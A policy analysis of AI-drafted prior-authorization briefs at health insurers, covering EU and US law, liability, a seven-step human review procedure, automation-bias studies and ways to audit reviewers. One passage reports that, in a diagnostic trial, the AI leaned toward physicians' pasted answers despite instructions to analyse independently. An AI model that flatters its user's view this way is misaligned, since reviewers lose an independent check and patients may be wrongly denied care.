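Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data-protection authorities advised in 2018 that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

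The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency to explain her score, but it would not disclose how it weighted the information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

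The court was trying to close something very like the accountability gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI-drafted brief. If an outside company's software recommends denial and the insurer's reviewers nearly always follow it, the recommendation might be the automated decision even though a physician signs each denial. The insurer could not then rely on the signature alone. Article 22 allows automated decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with explicit consent, and sets stricter conditions for health data. When the decision is allowed because of consent or a contract, the patient can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

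The ruling leaves room for argument. The court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and a brief with page references differs from an unexplained number. An insurer that runs its own software also holds all the information, so the patient would at least know whom to ask. A low override rate does not by itself prove that reviewers rely too heavily on the software, since they would also rarely override it if it were usually right.

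The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to "high-risk" uses, including AI that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public services such as healthcare. For private health insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing as high-risk uses, so it is less clear whether these rules also cover software that decides individual claims.

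A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a "preparatory" task and poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The Act's introductory text lists indexing, searching and translating files as examples of such tasks. A tool that labels the pages of a fax could therefore qualify. A brief that marks criteria as unmet and recommends denial would be much harder to call preparatory, because its purpose is to inform the decision. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate or predict their health. That would probably exclude a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care.

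The software maker is the first to judge whether the exemption applies and must document that judgement. The Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples, originally due in February 2026, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between its maker and the organisation that uses it. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that the maker is mainly responsible for technical documentation, quality management and showing that the product meets the rules. The organisation must follow the instructions, keep logs, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Patients can ask for a meaningful explanation of the AI's part in a decision. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of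 worldwide turnover.

Patients will have to wait for most of this. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as eligibility for public services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them from August 2026, the date Dennstädt and colleagues give. The GDPR and the *SCHUFA* ruling already apply.

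### Where liability should fall

One view is that the insurer alone should be liable to the patient, because it chooses the software, sets the workload and decides whether the brief recommends an answer, and because the patient can identify it without knowing how the decision was made. The California Legislature has long accepted the main part of this argument. Under the state's Civil Code, a health plan must use ordinary care in arranging medically necessary treatment, and a plan that gave physicians too little time to open a fax might well fail to do so. The plan is liable if such a failure leads to recommended care being denied, delayed or changed and the patient suffers substantial harm.

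Insurers facing liability for mistaken denials might approve doubtful treatment to avoid lawsuits and pass the cost on in premiums. But a duty of ordinary care would make them pay only for denials that reasonable care could have prevented. A more practical difficulty is that states cannot make insurers pay such damages for most people with coverage from a private employer, because the Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) that ERISA displaced similar claims under a Texas law.

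Others would put more responsibility on the clinician who signs. Patrick and Adamala want a licensed clinician to be accountable for every denial that AI has influenced, and they want that clinician's identity recorded. A physician whose own licence or reputation is at stake has a reason to open the file, and the patient has someone to question. Current laws only partly require this. Washington requires the notice to give the reviewer's credentials and specialty but does not expressly require the reviewer's name. Iowa requires the insurer to send its attestation of the reviewer's qualifications to the clinic, not to the patient.

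Holding the clinician mainly responsible would often punish the wrong person. A reviewer held to 15 cases an hour, like the former EviCore physician, does not set that pace. Blaming her would shift responsibility away from the managers who set it, as Green warned, and the insurer could replace her without changing anything else. It makes sense to hold a clinician accountable when she had the time, the record and the authority to disagree but signed without looking.

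One argument for holding the software maker responsible too is that only it can fix some faults. If a product reports unreadable pages as missing evidence, every insurer that uses it will produce the same wrongful denials, and they may all miss the pattern. KFF reports that some people have suggested the Food and Drug Administration should assess coverage algorithms before insurers use them, as it does with AI in medical devices. The EU has revised its product liability law to cover software. For products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person can seek compensation from the maker of a defective program without proving negligence. Whether a denial of coverage would count as an injury caused by software is untested.

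Makers reply that they cannot control how customers use their tools. An insurer might turn a cautious finding of "undocumented" into an automatic recommendation to deny, or ignore instructions to check the original record. The White House's framework partly supports this position, since it would stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. That protection is reasonable when an insurer misuses a sound product, but much less so when the product itself misreads a fax.

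In the injection case, responsibility would best be divided according to what each party could have prevented. The insurer should be liable to the patient for the whole loss, because she cannot be expected to find out whether the fault lay in the scanner, the settings or the physician's haste. The insurer could then recover a share from the software maker if the software hid the unreadable page. Small insurers may lack the bargaining power to secure that right by contract, which is a good reason for the law to provide it. The physician should face professional consequences only if she had a fair chance to check.

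None of this would help the woman in the self-funded plan unless Congress also changed ERISA. Patrick and Adamala would amend it to require disclosure of AI use, a named party responsible for each denial, and records that auditors can inspect. Those changes would make it much easier to identify who was at fault, but she would still need a right to damages to recover her two months' wages.

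## What the reviewer should have to do

Most of the laws on AI denials require a clinician to take part but leave open what she must do before signing. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a proposal for governing AI in pharmacies, notes that a "human in the loop" can be someone who quickly acknowledges an alert or someone who makes an independent assessment and has the authority to act on it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, want health institutions to settle in advance who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to overrule the software, and how the reviewer documents it. For a denial that begins as an AI-drafted brief, those questions lead to a procedure of seven steps:

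1. The insurer assigns a reviewer who knows the field and has no target for denials.
2. The reviewer reads the record and enters a provisional answer before she sees the brief.
3. She checks every criterion marked "unmet" or "undocumented" against the original record.
4. If a document or fact is missing, she asks for it before denying.
5. If she is still in doubt, she speaks with the treating clinician.
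6. She writes the reasons for a denial in her own words.
7. The system logs what she read and what she changed.

The experiments below mainly concern steps 2 and 3. The case for the other steps is based on reasoning and on what went wrong at particular insurers.

### A reviewer who is free to disagree

An insurer can send a possible denial to any licensed physician or only to a specialist in the relevant field. A general physician is easier to find and can apply a numerical criterion, such as 50% less pain for three months, as well as a specialist can. But a specialist is more likely to know where to look for the evidence. A pain physician, for example, would expect physiotherapists to record pain scores and would check their notes. The mammogram study suggested that experience also gives some protection against bad advice. A workable compromise is to let any reviewer approve a request but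 require a specialist for denials that depend on clinical judgement.

The reviewer should have no target for denials, savings or length of stay, and her rating should not depend on how often she agrees with the software. A quota for cases per hour can do similar damage. At the 15 cases an hour that a former EviCore physician described, a reviewer who opens a long record will miss her quota. Insurers need to plan workloads and notice careless reviewers, but they can do this by allowing more time for longer files and having a second clinician decide some of each reviewer's cases again to check the decisions.

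A reviewer's authority has to include the practical means to use it. In their guidance for hospitals and clinics, Dennstädt and colleagues say that staff who oversee a high-risk AI system need the authority and the technical ability to adapt it or switch it off. A coverage reviewer should be able to report a fault to a named person who can shut down the software, though she doesn't need to be able to do so herself. She should also be able to approve a request without a manager's consent and put a case on hold while she asks for records. The form she fills in should make approving no more work than denying.

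### What to read first

Insurers have at least four ways to combine the record with the AI's work when a request might end in denial.

| Design | What the reviewer has when she forms her first view | What the AI adds later |
|---|---|---|
| No AI summary in possible denials | The record | Nothing |
| Record first, draft second | The record | Its findings and perhaps a recommendation |
| Summary without a recommendation | The AI's summary and findings, with the record available | Nothing |
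| Full draft with linked sources | The AI's summary, findings and recommendation, with links into the record | Nothing |

Under the first design, from Mello and colleagues, insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the harder ones without an AI-curated summary or a recommended denial. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, supports their concern about showing reviewers the AI's recommendation. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion made the same mistake more often than people who had not, and adding explanations or highlighted text did not remove the difference. When shown only the AI's label, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong, and participants recruited online got 75.5% wrong.

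That comparison covers only questions the AI got wrong, so it leaves out the help people lose when the AI is right. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) measured that help in a randomized trial with 70 American physicians. The physicians scored 75% on written diagnostic cases using ordinary reference sources, and 82% or 85% with a customised version of GPT-4, depending on when they saw its answer. But a diagnostic aid can suggest a disease the doctor hadn't considered, while a coverage reviewer already has the list of criteria and mostly needs to find facts. An index of the record, with no summary or findings, would give her some of the same help and seems compatible with the first design.

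The second design, record first and draft second, gives the reviewer the AI's help only after she has committed to an answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think the problem through. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, so an insurer can't assume that every reviewer will gain equally. People also tend to dislike the versions that work best, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

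The most useful test of this design with experts is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after entering their own. When the AI reported that a finding was present, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

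The second group was less influenced by the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where experts seldom disagree, its accuracy was 66% when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the group that saw the AI first. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Both the differences and the groups were small. Once the radiologists had committed to their answers, they revised only 70 of 10,560. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, interviews with clinicians likewise suggested that they anchored on the diagnoses they had listed without help.

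In the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer first made no significant difference to physicians' overall scores. Those who saw it first did score 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most in practice. But the AI alone scored at least as high as the physicians who used it, so following it closely was usually wise. An insurer could expect the same result only if its briefs were as reliable.

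Physicians in the trial's second group pasted their own answers into the software along with the case. The software was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it leaned towards that answer. An insurer should therefore have the software finish and lock the brief before the reviewer enters anything, because a brief written afterwards may only repeat the reviewer's opinion.

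Neither experiment found a large increase in time spent. Radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. In the diagnostic trial, physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case and those who saw the AI first took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the procedure widened the gap from 57 to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant.

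The closest evidence on the third design, a summary without a recommendation, comes from a much simpler task. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose 12 houses so that a model's predictions were wrong for half of them.

| What participants saw | Same answer as the model when it was wrong | Different answer when it was right |
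|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence for and against it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 53% | 24% |

All three groups took about 18 minutes. Hiding the prediction reduced overreliance, but people rejected far fewer correct answers when they could compare the evidence for every possible price. A brief built this way would set out the evidence in the record for approval and for denial, without recommending either.

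Removing the recommendation also has a drawback. On these figures, people without it copied about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong predictions but rejected about 7 more of every 100 right ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, removing the recommendation helps only when more than about a quarter of the predictions are wrong, assuming that people would behave the same way with a better model. But the mistakes are not equally bad when the recommendation is to deny coverage. Copying a wrong one leaves a patient without care she qualifies for, while rejecting a right one usually costs the insurer the price of a treatment. So even an insurer with fairly accurate briefs could have good reason to leave the recommendation out.

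This design can't correct for incomplete evidence. In a follow-up study, the evidence on one house pointed to the wrong price, and every participant who could compare all three prices chose that price. Even without its last line, the Nevada brief would mislead a reviewer in the same way, because the table would still mark the relief from the first injection "undocumented".

The strongest result for linked sources comes from *Traceable Text* (2024), a study of 21 people reading medical notes with AI summaries. Clicking a phrase in the summary took the reader to the matching passage in the note. When the summary contained an error or an unsupported claim, readers answered 70% of the questions correctly with the links and 12.5% without them. The links also cut the time per question from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. The study's questions required readers to notice where the summary and note disagreed,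 which favours a tool for comparing the two, but the effect is still large.

Links to whole documents are less useful than exact quotations, because the reader still has to find the passage and may take the citation itself as proof. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) therefore tests whether language models can supply exact quotations. It checks whether each claim has a citation, whether the quoted words appear in the source, and whether they are enough to support the claim. An insurer could require any finding that counts against a patient to pass all three checks.

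But a quotation can't prove that a fact is missing from a file. Committing to an answer first doesn't protect a reviewer from a misleading source, either. The physicians Chanda and colleagues studied had already answered each question themselves, and every rating appeared below an instruction to judge the source separately from the answer. They still often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

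For possible denials, these results favour having reviewers read the record before the brief. Reading in that order makes them somewhat less likely to follow the AI in either direction, and when the brief points towards denial, the mistakes this order prevents are the ones that harm patients. The brief should contain findings with exact quotations but no recommendation. An insurer that has never measured how often its reviewers catch a faulty brief has no evidence that they can use the briefs safely, so it should go further and adopt the rule Mello and colleagues propose. The full draft with links is the weakest choice for a denial, though the links are worth keeping.

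Two problems can undermine any of these designs. First, if reviewers receive only requests that the software declined to approve, they know it found a problem with each one. Mixing in some requests that it would have approved weakens this signal but adds reviews. Second, a reviewer in a hurry can enter a provisional "deny" without opening the file, just to unlock the brief. The software should therefore require an answer on each criterion, with a page number, and accept "cannot tell".

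### Checking the findings against the record

Once the brief is open, the reviewer must first check the criteria marked "unmet" or "undocumented", because a denial rests on them. In the Nevada brief, one of the eight findings is marked this way. The reviewer can stop there or check the other findings too, which is safer for the insurer because it also loses money when the software wrongly marks a criterion as met.

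For an "unmet" criterion, the reviewer needs a passage in the original notes showing that the patient fails it. For an "undocumented" one, she has to search the patient's records. She should start with the pages that the software could not read or extracted nothing from, then go to the kind of document that normally contains the fact, such as therapy notes for movement or pharmacy records for past drugs. A keyword search helps with typed pages but not with handwriting that the software has turned into fragments of text.

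Software could also help by listing what the summary left out. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags sentences in the source that may be important and are missing from an AI summary. In a small trial, clinicians working alone pointed out 50.4% of the important omissions. With the tool, the clinician or the software pointed out 79%. That figure counts omissions the software flagged even if the clinician ignored them, and the improvement in what the clinicians found themselves was not statistically significant. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper. The tool looks promising for showing reviewers where to search, but the trial doesn't show that it leads to better decisions.

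Searching all of a long file may take too long. The insurer should let the reviewer stop early, provided an incomplete search leads to a question for the clinic and never directly to a denial.

### Asking before denying

The reviewer first has to work out whether the request is missing documents or the patient's record lacks the necessary information. *CHI-Bench* (2026), the simulated test of AI agents also known as χ-Bench, includes both problems in its 25 tasks for the clinic's side. In 12 tasks, the request comes back because documents are missing, and the agent has to find them. In five others, the record lacks the necessary information, so the agent must go back to the clinician who ordered the care. The designers chose these numbers, which do not show how common each problem is in practice. If nobody has ever measured the patient's pain relief, an insurer that asks the clinic to "send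 more records" will only get the same records again.

According to Stanford Health Policy, insurers have no direct access to patients' medical records and rely on summaries, often prepared by non-clinical staff at clinics and hospitals. Missing information in the file is therefore weak evidence that the patient doesn't need the treatment. A good request for more information names the missing fact and the ways to prove it. In the injection case, it could read: "Please send the percentage and duration of pain relief after the January injection, or any dated pain scores from February to April."

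Asking the clinic for missing information takes time, and an insurer that wanted to stall could ask repeatedly. The insurer should therefore send one request that covers every gap, within a day of finding them. If care is urgent, the reviewer should telephone the clinic. If the clinic doesn't answer before the legal deadline, the insurer may have to deny coverage, but the notice should state that a document is missing. When the document arrives, the insurer should reopen the case without a formal appeal.

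Talking to the treating clinician is better for questions that documents don't answer, such as why the patient can't take the usual drug or whether anyone at home can help her to the bathroom. Insurers often offer this conversation only after a denial, when the reviewer has a decision to defend and the clinician has to argue against it. If they talk before the decision, the reviewer can just ask for the missing information.

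Calls take time on both sides, and two busy physicians can take days to find an hour when both are free. Calls may also favour patients whose doctors are persistent or persuasive. The insurer should require a call only when a denial would depend on clinical judgement or conflicting evidence, and let a nurse or therapist at the clinic answer factual questions. The reviewer should have the record open during the call and write down any new fact she learns. If the fact matters, she can ask the clinic to confirm it in a short message.

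### Written reasons and a log

If the reviewer decides to deny, she should write the clinical reasons before any software drafts the letter. The reasons should identify the criterion, what the record shows, where she looked and what evidence would change the decision. Suppose the Nevada fax had contained no physiotherapy note and the clinic had not replied. The physician might write:

*The clinic's note of 2 June reports a good response to the January injection but does not say how much the pain fell or for how long. I read the whole fax and found no later pain scores. We asked the clinic for them on 9 June and have had no answer. Scores showing at least 50% relief for three months would meet this criterion.*

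A reviewer could not honestly write this without opening the fax. But she can copy or lightly reword the brief, so the insurer should keep the AI's wording out of the box where she writes. Software can still add the appeal instructions, correct the spelling and translate the letter, since physicians' writing is not always clear to patients.

It may also be worth adding a line to the form where the reviewer writes the best reason to approve the request. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites a study in which making people consider why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance. Reviewers may find this tedious, so an insurer should require it only for denials.

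The log should contain the brief and the policy version, the provisional answer, the pages the reviewer opened and when, her changes to the findings, and any requests or calls. It can show that a page was on the screen but not that anyone read it. If managers use it to rank reviewers, people will learn to click through every page. It is most useful in later audits, where it can help auditors work out how a wrong denial happened.

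### The injection case again

The Nevada plan assigns the request for a second injection to a pain physician who has no target to meet. The software shows her the 14-page fax and an index, but not yet the brief.

She reads the clinic's note and wonders what "good response" means. The index lists page 11 as "physiotherapy, 22 April, handwriting not readable". She can read the handwriting that the software could not, and the pain scores show that the patient qualifies. She enters "met, page 11" for the criterion on earlier relief. She therefore finds the missing note at step 2, before she knows that the software has marked the criterion "undocumented".

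She then opens the brief, sees the conflict, corrects the finding and approves the injection. She doesn't need to ask for documents, call the clinic or write reasons for a denial. She also reports the unread page, because the software may have missed handwritten notes in other patients' files.

If she had skimmed past page 11, she would have gone back to it at step 3, because the software could not read it. If the scan had been too faint for her to read as well, she would probably have gotten the scores from the clinic within a day or two by asking her question at step 4.

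### What full review costs

If an insurer has 15,000 possible denials a year and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 3,750 hours. If a full-time reviewer works 1,700 hours a year, the insurer needs about 2.2 full-time reviewers.

| Minutes per case | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 3,750 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 7,500 | 4.4 |

Five minutes would be enough for a duplicate request or a short form but not for many medical records. Fifteen minutes should cover a file like the Nevada fax, and thirty allows for a longer record or a call. The insurer would also need spare capacity for training, overlapping holidays and the occasional 200-page file. Making reviewers answer before they see the brief would add about 380 hours a year if it took an extra 92 seconds per case, as in the diagnostic trial.

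Full human review before a denial gives up some of the saving that made the AI attractive. Mello and colleagues accept this, calling thorough review necessary "even if less time is saved". Most of the saving remains, however, because insurers approve the great majority of requests, and software can speed up many of those approvals without putting any patient at risk of a wrongful denial.

If the 15,000 possible denials come from 200,000 requests, the other 185,000 are approvals. The software has to save only 1.2 minutes of staff time on each approval to offset a 15-minute review of every possible denial, or 2.4 minutes to offset a 30-minute review. This treats all hours as equal, but a physician's hour costs more than a clerk's. If it costs three times as much, the software would have to save 3.6 minutes per approval to cover the cost of 15-minute reviews, which still seems modest for work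 that involves reading a fax and looking up a policy. These figures also overstate the extra time needed, because physicians already spend some time on these cases. If they spend four minutes on each, that accounts for 1,000 of the 3,750 hours that 15-minute reviews would take.

The objection is much stronger when the software approves few requests. If it left half of the 200,000 requests for human review, reviewing them for 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or almost 15 full-time reviewers. The insurer could then be tempted to shorten the reviews. It should instead find out why so many valid requests don't qualify for automatic approval, and let nurses approve the clear ones before they reach a physician.

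Specialist review is harder to organise than it looks from the totals, because two or three people can't cover spinal injections, cancer drugs, heart tests and rehabilitation. A small insurer would need part-time specialists or a panel shared with other plans, and would have to pay the reviewers for their time, not for each denial.

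## Checking afterwards whether the review works

An insurer can adopt every step of this procedure and still not know whether its reviewers notice when a brief is wrong. The insurer probably already tracks how often they reject the AI's recommendation and how often patients win on appeal, but both figures can be the same whether the review works well or badly. To find out, it has to test reviewers on briefs with known errors and have someone re-examine a sample of finished cases.

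### What happens to 1,800 mistakes

Suppose the insurer with 15,000 possible denials a year uses software that recommends denial in all of them, and 12% of the recommendations are wrong. The software would then recommend denying care to 1,800 patients who qualify for it. The table shows what happens to them under two catch rates.

| | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,800 | 1,800 |
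| Corrections by reviewers | 540 | 1,440 |
| Wrongful denials sent to patients | 1,260 | 360 |
| Reversals, if 11.5% appeal and all of them win | 145 | 41 |
| Wrongful denials that still stand | 1,115 | 319 |

The error rate and catch rates are invented, but 11.5% is the Medicare Advantage appeal rate for 2024. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. This simplifies the sums and doesn't affect the number of wrongful denials. The table also assumes that wrongly refused patients are as likely to appeal as correctly refused ones.

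That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. If wrongly refused patients appealed at three times the average rate, about 435 of the 1,260 would win and 825 denials would still stand. KFF found that the share of denials appealed varied by insurer, from 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. At those rates, appeals would correct about 20 and 250 of the 1,260 denials, respectively.

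Improving review would help many more patients than increasing appeals. Doubling the appeal rate from 11.5% to 23% would reverse another 145 denials. Raising the catch rate from 30% to 80% would prevent 900 denials, and those patients would not have to wait for an appeal.

If the brief contains findings but no recommendation, the insurer can do the same calculation for wrong findings that would lead to a denial.

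### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is easy to collect because the software records every rejected recommendation. In the example with the 30% catch rate, reviewers reject 540 of 15,000 recommendations, or 3.6%.

Another insurer with the same number of cases might have better software and more careful reviewers. Only 4.5% of its recommendations are wrong (675), and the reviewers catch 80% of those, so they reject 540 and the override rate is again 3.6%. But this insurer sends out 135 wrongful denials and the first sends out 1,260, a difference that a regulator could not see from the override rates alone.

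The figure is even less informative if reviewers sometimes reject correct recommendations. A reviewer who rejected 540 recommendations at random would also have a 3.6% override rate, but would catch only about 65 of the 1,800 mistakes. An override target would therefore be a bad idea, because reviewers could meet it without reading the files.

The override rate is still somewhat useful as a warning sign. If it drops from 3.6% to 1% in the month after a software update, either the briefs have improved or the reviewers have stopped checking them, and the insurer should find out which. Kellogg and colleagues sensibly list acceptance and editing rates as measures of what users prefer, and would have experts score a sample of the AI's output to measure accuracy.

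### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed in a reviewer's queue. To make one, the insurer can take a closed file in which independent clinicians agree the patient qualified, and change the identifying details. It then alters the brief to support denial, perhaps by citing an expired policy or leaving out a drug the patient had tried. The reviewer handles the case like any other request, and the system stops the decision before a letter goes out.

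If reviewers catch 15 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. The interval is wide because the sample is small, but it still rules out a catch rate of 80%. If reviewers caught 60 of 200, the interval would narrow to 24–37%.

The result also helps the insurer interpret its override rate. If reviewers rejected 540 recommendations and catch about 30% of the wrong ones, there were probably around 1,800 wrong ones, of which 1,260 got through. Given the interval from 50 cases, the number that got through could be anywhere from about 700 to 2,300. This calculation assumes that all 540 rejections were right and that seeded errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

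The last assumption is the method's main weakness. A misspelled drug name is much easier to spot than a missing page, so an insurer could get almost any catch rate it wanted by choosing which errors to plant. It should copy errors found in its own past briefs, in roughly the same proportions, and report the catch rate for each type. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, or become unusually alert if tests are frequent. Some test briefs should correctly support a denial, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every brief would get a perfect score.

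Fifty test cases at 15 minutes each take 12.5 hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing them, which is little compared with the 3,750 hours the reviews take each year. But the insurer should not rank individual reviewers on a handful of tests. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average will still miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. If the whole team misses a particular type of error, the workload or the design of the brief is more likely to be the cause than one person's carelessness.

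### A second look at finished cases

Seeded cases test the reviewers but can't show how many real patients the insurer has wrongly refused. To estimate that, the insurer can draw a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and ask other clinicians to decide them again. These clinicians should have the original record and the policy, but not the brief or the first reviewer's reasons.

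In the example with the 30% catch rate, the insurer issues 14,460 denials, of which 8.7% are wrong. A sample of 300 would include about 26 wrongful denials. From that, the insurer could estimate that between 6% and 12% of all its denials were wrong, which would affect roughly 870 to 1,800 patients. At half an hour each, the 300 reviews would take 150 hours.

The first reviewer may be right even when the second disagrees. The four heart specialists ProPublica consulted about the Ohio welder did not all agree. A third clinician can settle disputed cases, and having two people independently re-examine some of the sample would show how often competent reviewers disagree.

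A second reviewer also can't find a page that never reached the insurer, so for part of the sample the insurer should ask the clinic for the full record. Ideally, it would use outside clinicians, because its own staff may share the assumptions that led to the denials, and pay those clinicians the same whatever they conclude. When the insurer finds a wrongful denial in the sample, it should reopen the case and tell the patient.

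Kellogg and colleagues suggest a cheaper system for monitoring AI in hospitals, in which a second AI model checks large numbers of outputs and people review the ones it flags. They add that the second model needs checking too. An insurer could use this system to check far more briefs than people could read. But if the second model receives the same garbled text from a fax, it will miss the same page, so the insurer still needs the random sample.

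They also recommend that staff regularly do important tasks without AI, to keep their skills. If an insurer chose at random which requests staff decide without a brief, and clinicians later re-examined samples decided with and without one, the insurer could also see whether its briefs lead to more or fewer wrongful denials.

### Review times, patient groups and stored copies

**Time per case** is easy to measure and good at exposing the worst practices. Nobody can read a medical record in one second, the pace alleged in the Cigna suit. But a long time proves little, because the file may have been open on the screen while the reviewer did something else. An average also hides how time varies between cases. Comparing review time with file length is better. If reviewers spend as long on 200 pages as on 10, they are probably not reading the longer files. Insurers' published response times don't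 help, because they include the hours or days a request waits in a queue.

**Comparing patient groups** can reveal errors that mainly affect certain patients. A higher denial rate among women or older patients is a reason to look further, but it may reflect differences in the services they requested. The insurer learns more by comparing rates of wrongful denial, which it gets from the blind second review. These rates are imprecise when samples are small. If three of 30 re-examined denials are wrong, the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 26%. The insurer therefore has to take larger samples from the groups it is most concerned about, which should include people whose clinics send faxes and people with very long records, as well as groups defined by sex, race, age or language.

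**Stored copies** make the other checks possible. Besides the brief and the policy version, which are already in the review log, the insurer should keep the pages as they arrived and the version and settings of the software. If the insurer runs the request again a year later, the model may give a different answer, and Kellogg and colleagues note that users don't always know when a vendor has updated it. KFF reports that the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an automated review system at any time, and an inspector would learn much less without the old briefs. However, keeping the briefs gives the insurer more health data to protect.

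An insurer may have too many AI tools to do all this for each one. Mello and colleagues mention an insurer with 1,000 tools and think meaningful oversight of that many is unrealistic. They would most closely scrutinize tools that could wrongly indicate that a request does not qualify.

### What an overturned denial proves

Among the largest insurers in 2025, 67% of appealed denials of standard requests were overturned in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the federal marketplace, according to KFF. These rates cover only denials that were appealed, so by themselves they don't show that Medicare Advantage plans make the worst first decisions.

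Medicare Advantage's higher overturn rate may also partly reflect better review of appeals. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two programmes. KFF reports that federal inspectors suggested this gives the plans a reason to look more carefully at the first appeal.

A low overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16% of appealed denials in its marketplace plans. Its first decisions may have been unusually accurate, or its appeal reviewers may have been unusually reluctant to disagree with a colleague. Any insurer could lower its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals.

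An overturned denial does prove that a patient had to appeal for coverage the insurer then agreed to provide. To learn whether the first review failed, the insurer should record why it changed its mind:

- If it reversed the denial on the same record, the brief or the reviewer probably made a mistake.
- If the decisive page was in the original fax but the software had not read it, other patients' faxes need checking.
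- If the clinic sent a new document, the first decision may have been reasonable, but the insurer should ask why nobody requested the document earlier.

Even with these reasons, the overturn rate covers only people who appealed. If the brief's mistakes mostly affect patients who are too ill to appeal, the insurer's overturn rate could look reassuring even though the problem is serious.

### What insurers must publish

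The federal rule CMS-0057-F requires insurers to post their denial rates each year and list the services that need authorization. It also covers state-run Medicaid and the related programme for children. The first figures, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, a template issued in July, sets out what the figures must contain.

| Figure for medical services other than drugs | Standard requests | Urgent requests |
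|---|---|---|
| Share approved and share denied | Required | Required |
| Mean and median time to a decision | Required | Required |
| Share approved after appeal | Required | Optional |
| Share approved after extra review time | Required, for both types together | Required, for both types together |
| Number of requests and appeals | Optional | Optional |
| Reasons for denial, type of service, patient group or use of AI | Not included | Not included |

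The missing counts make the percentages hard to use. CMS's template gives the example of an insurer with 50,000 standard requests, 10,000 denials, 5,000 appeals and 3,000 approvals after appeal. CMS expects this insurer to report that it approved 60% of appeals. But the 3,000 approvals are also 30% of denials and 6% of requests, and the rule does not specify which total to use. KFF had to leave one Medicaid insurer out of its appeals analysis because it used a different total. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

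Compliance has been fairly good. *CMS-0057-F* (2026), a guide for hospitals by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, cites a finding by AuthDenied, an independent project that collects the disclosures, that 92% of the plans had published their figures by 21 July. AuthDenied calculates that patients appealed 7.3% of denials and that the median plan reversed its decision in 52.6% of those appeals. Its median denial rate for Medicare Advantage is 7.2%, while KFF's average is 12%. KFF covered only the largest insurers and gave more weight to those with more members, so both figures could be right.

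Some differences are harder to explain. KFF's first look at the disclosures, *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (April 2026), reported that UnitedHealthcare approved 95% of requests in Medicare Advantage. KFF's fuller analysis in August found that the company denied 17% of standard Medicare Advantage requests. The April figure may combine contracts or types of request differently, but someone comparing plans could not tell whether it does.

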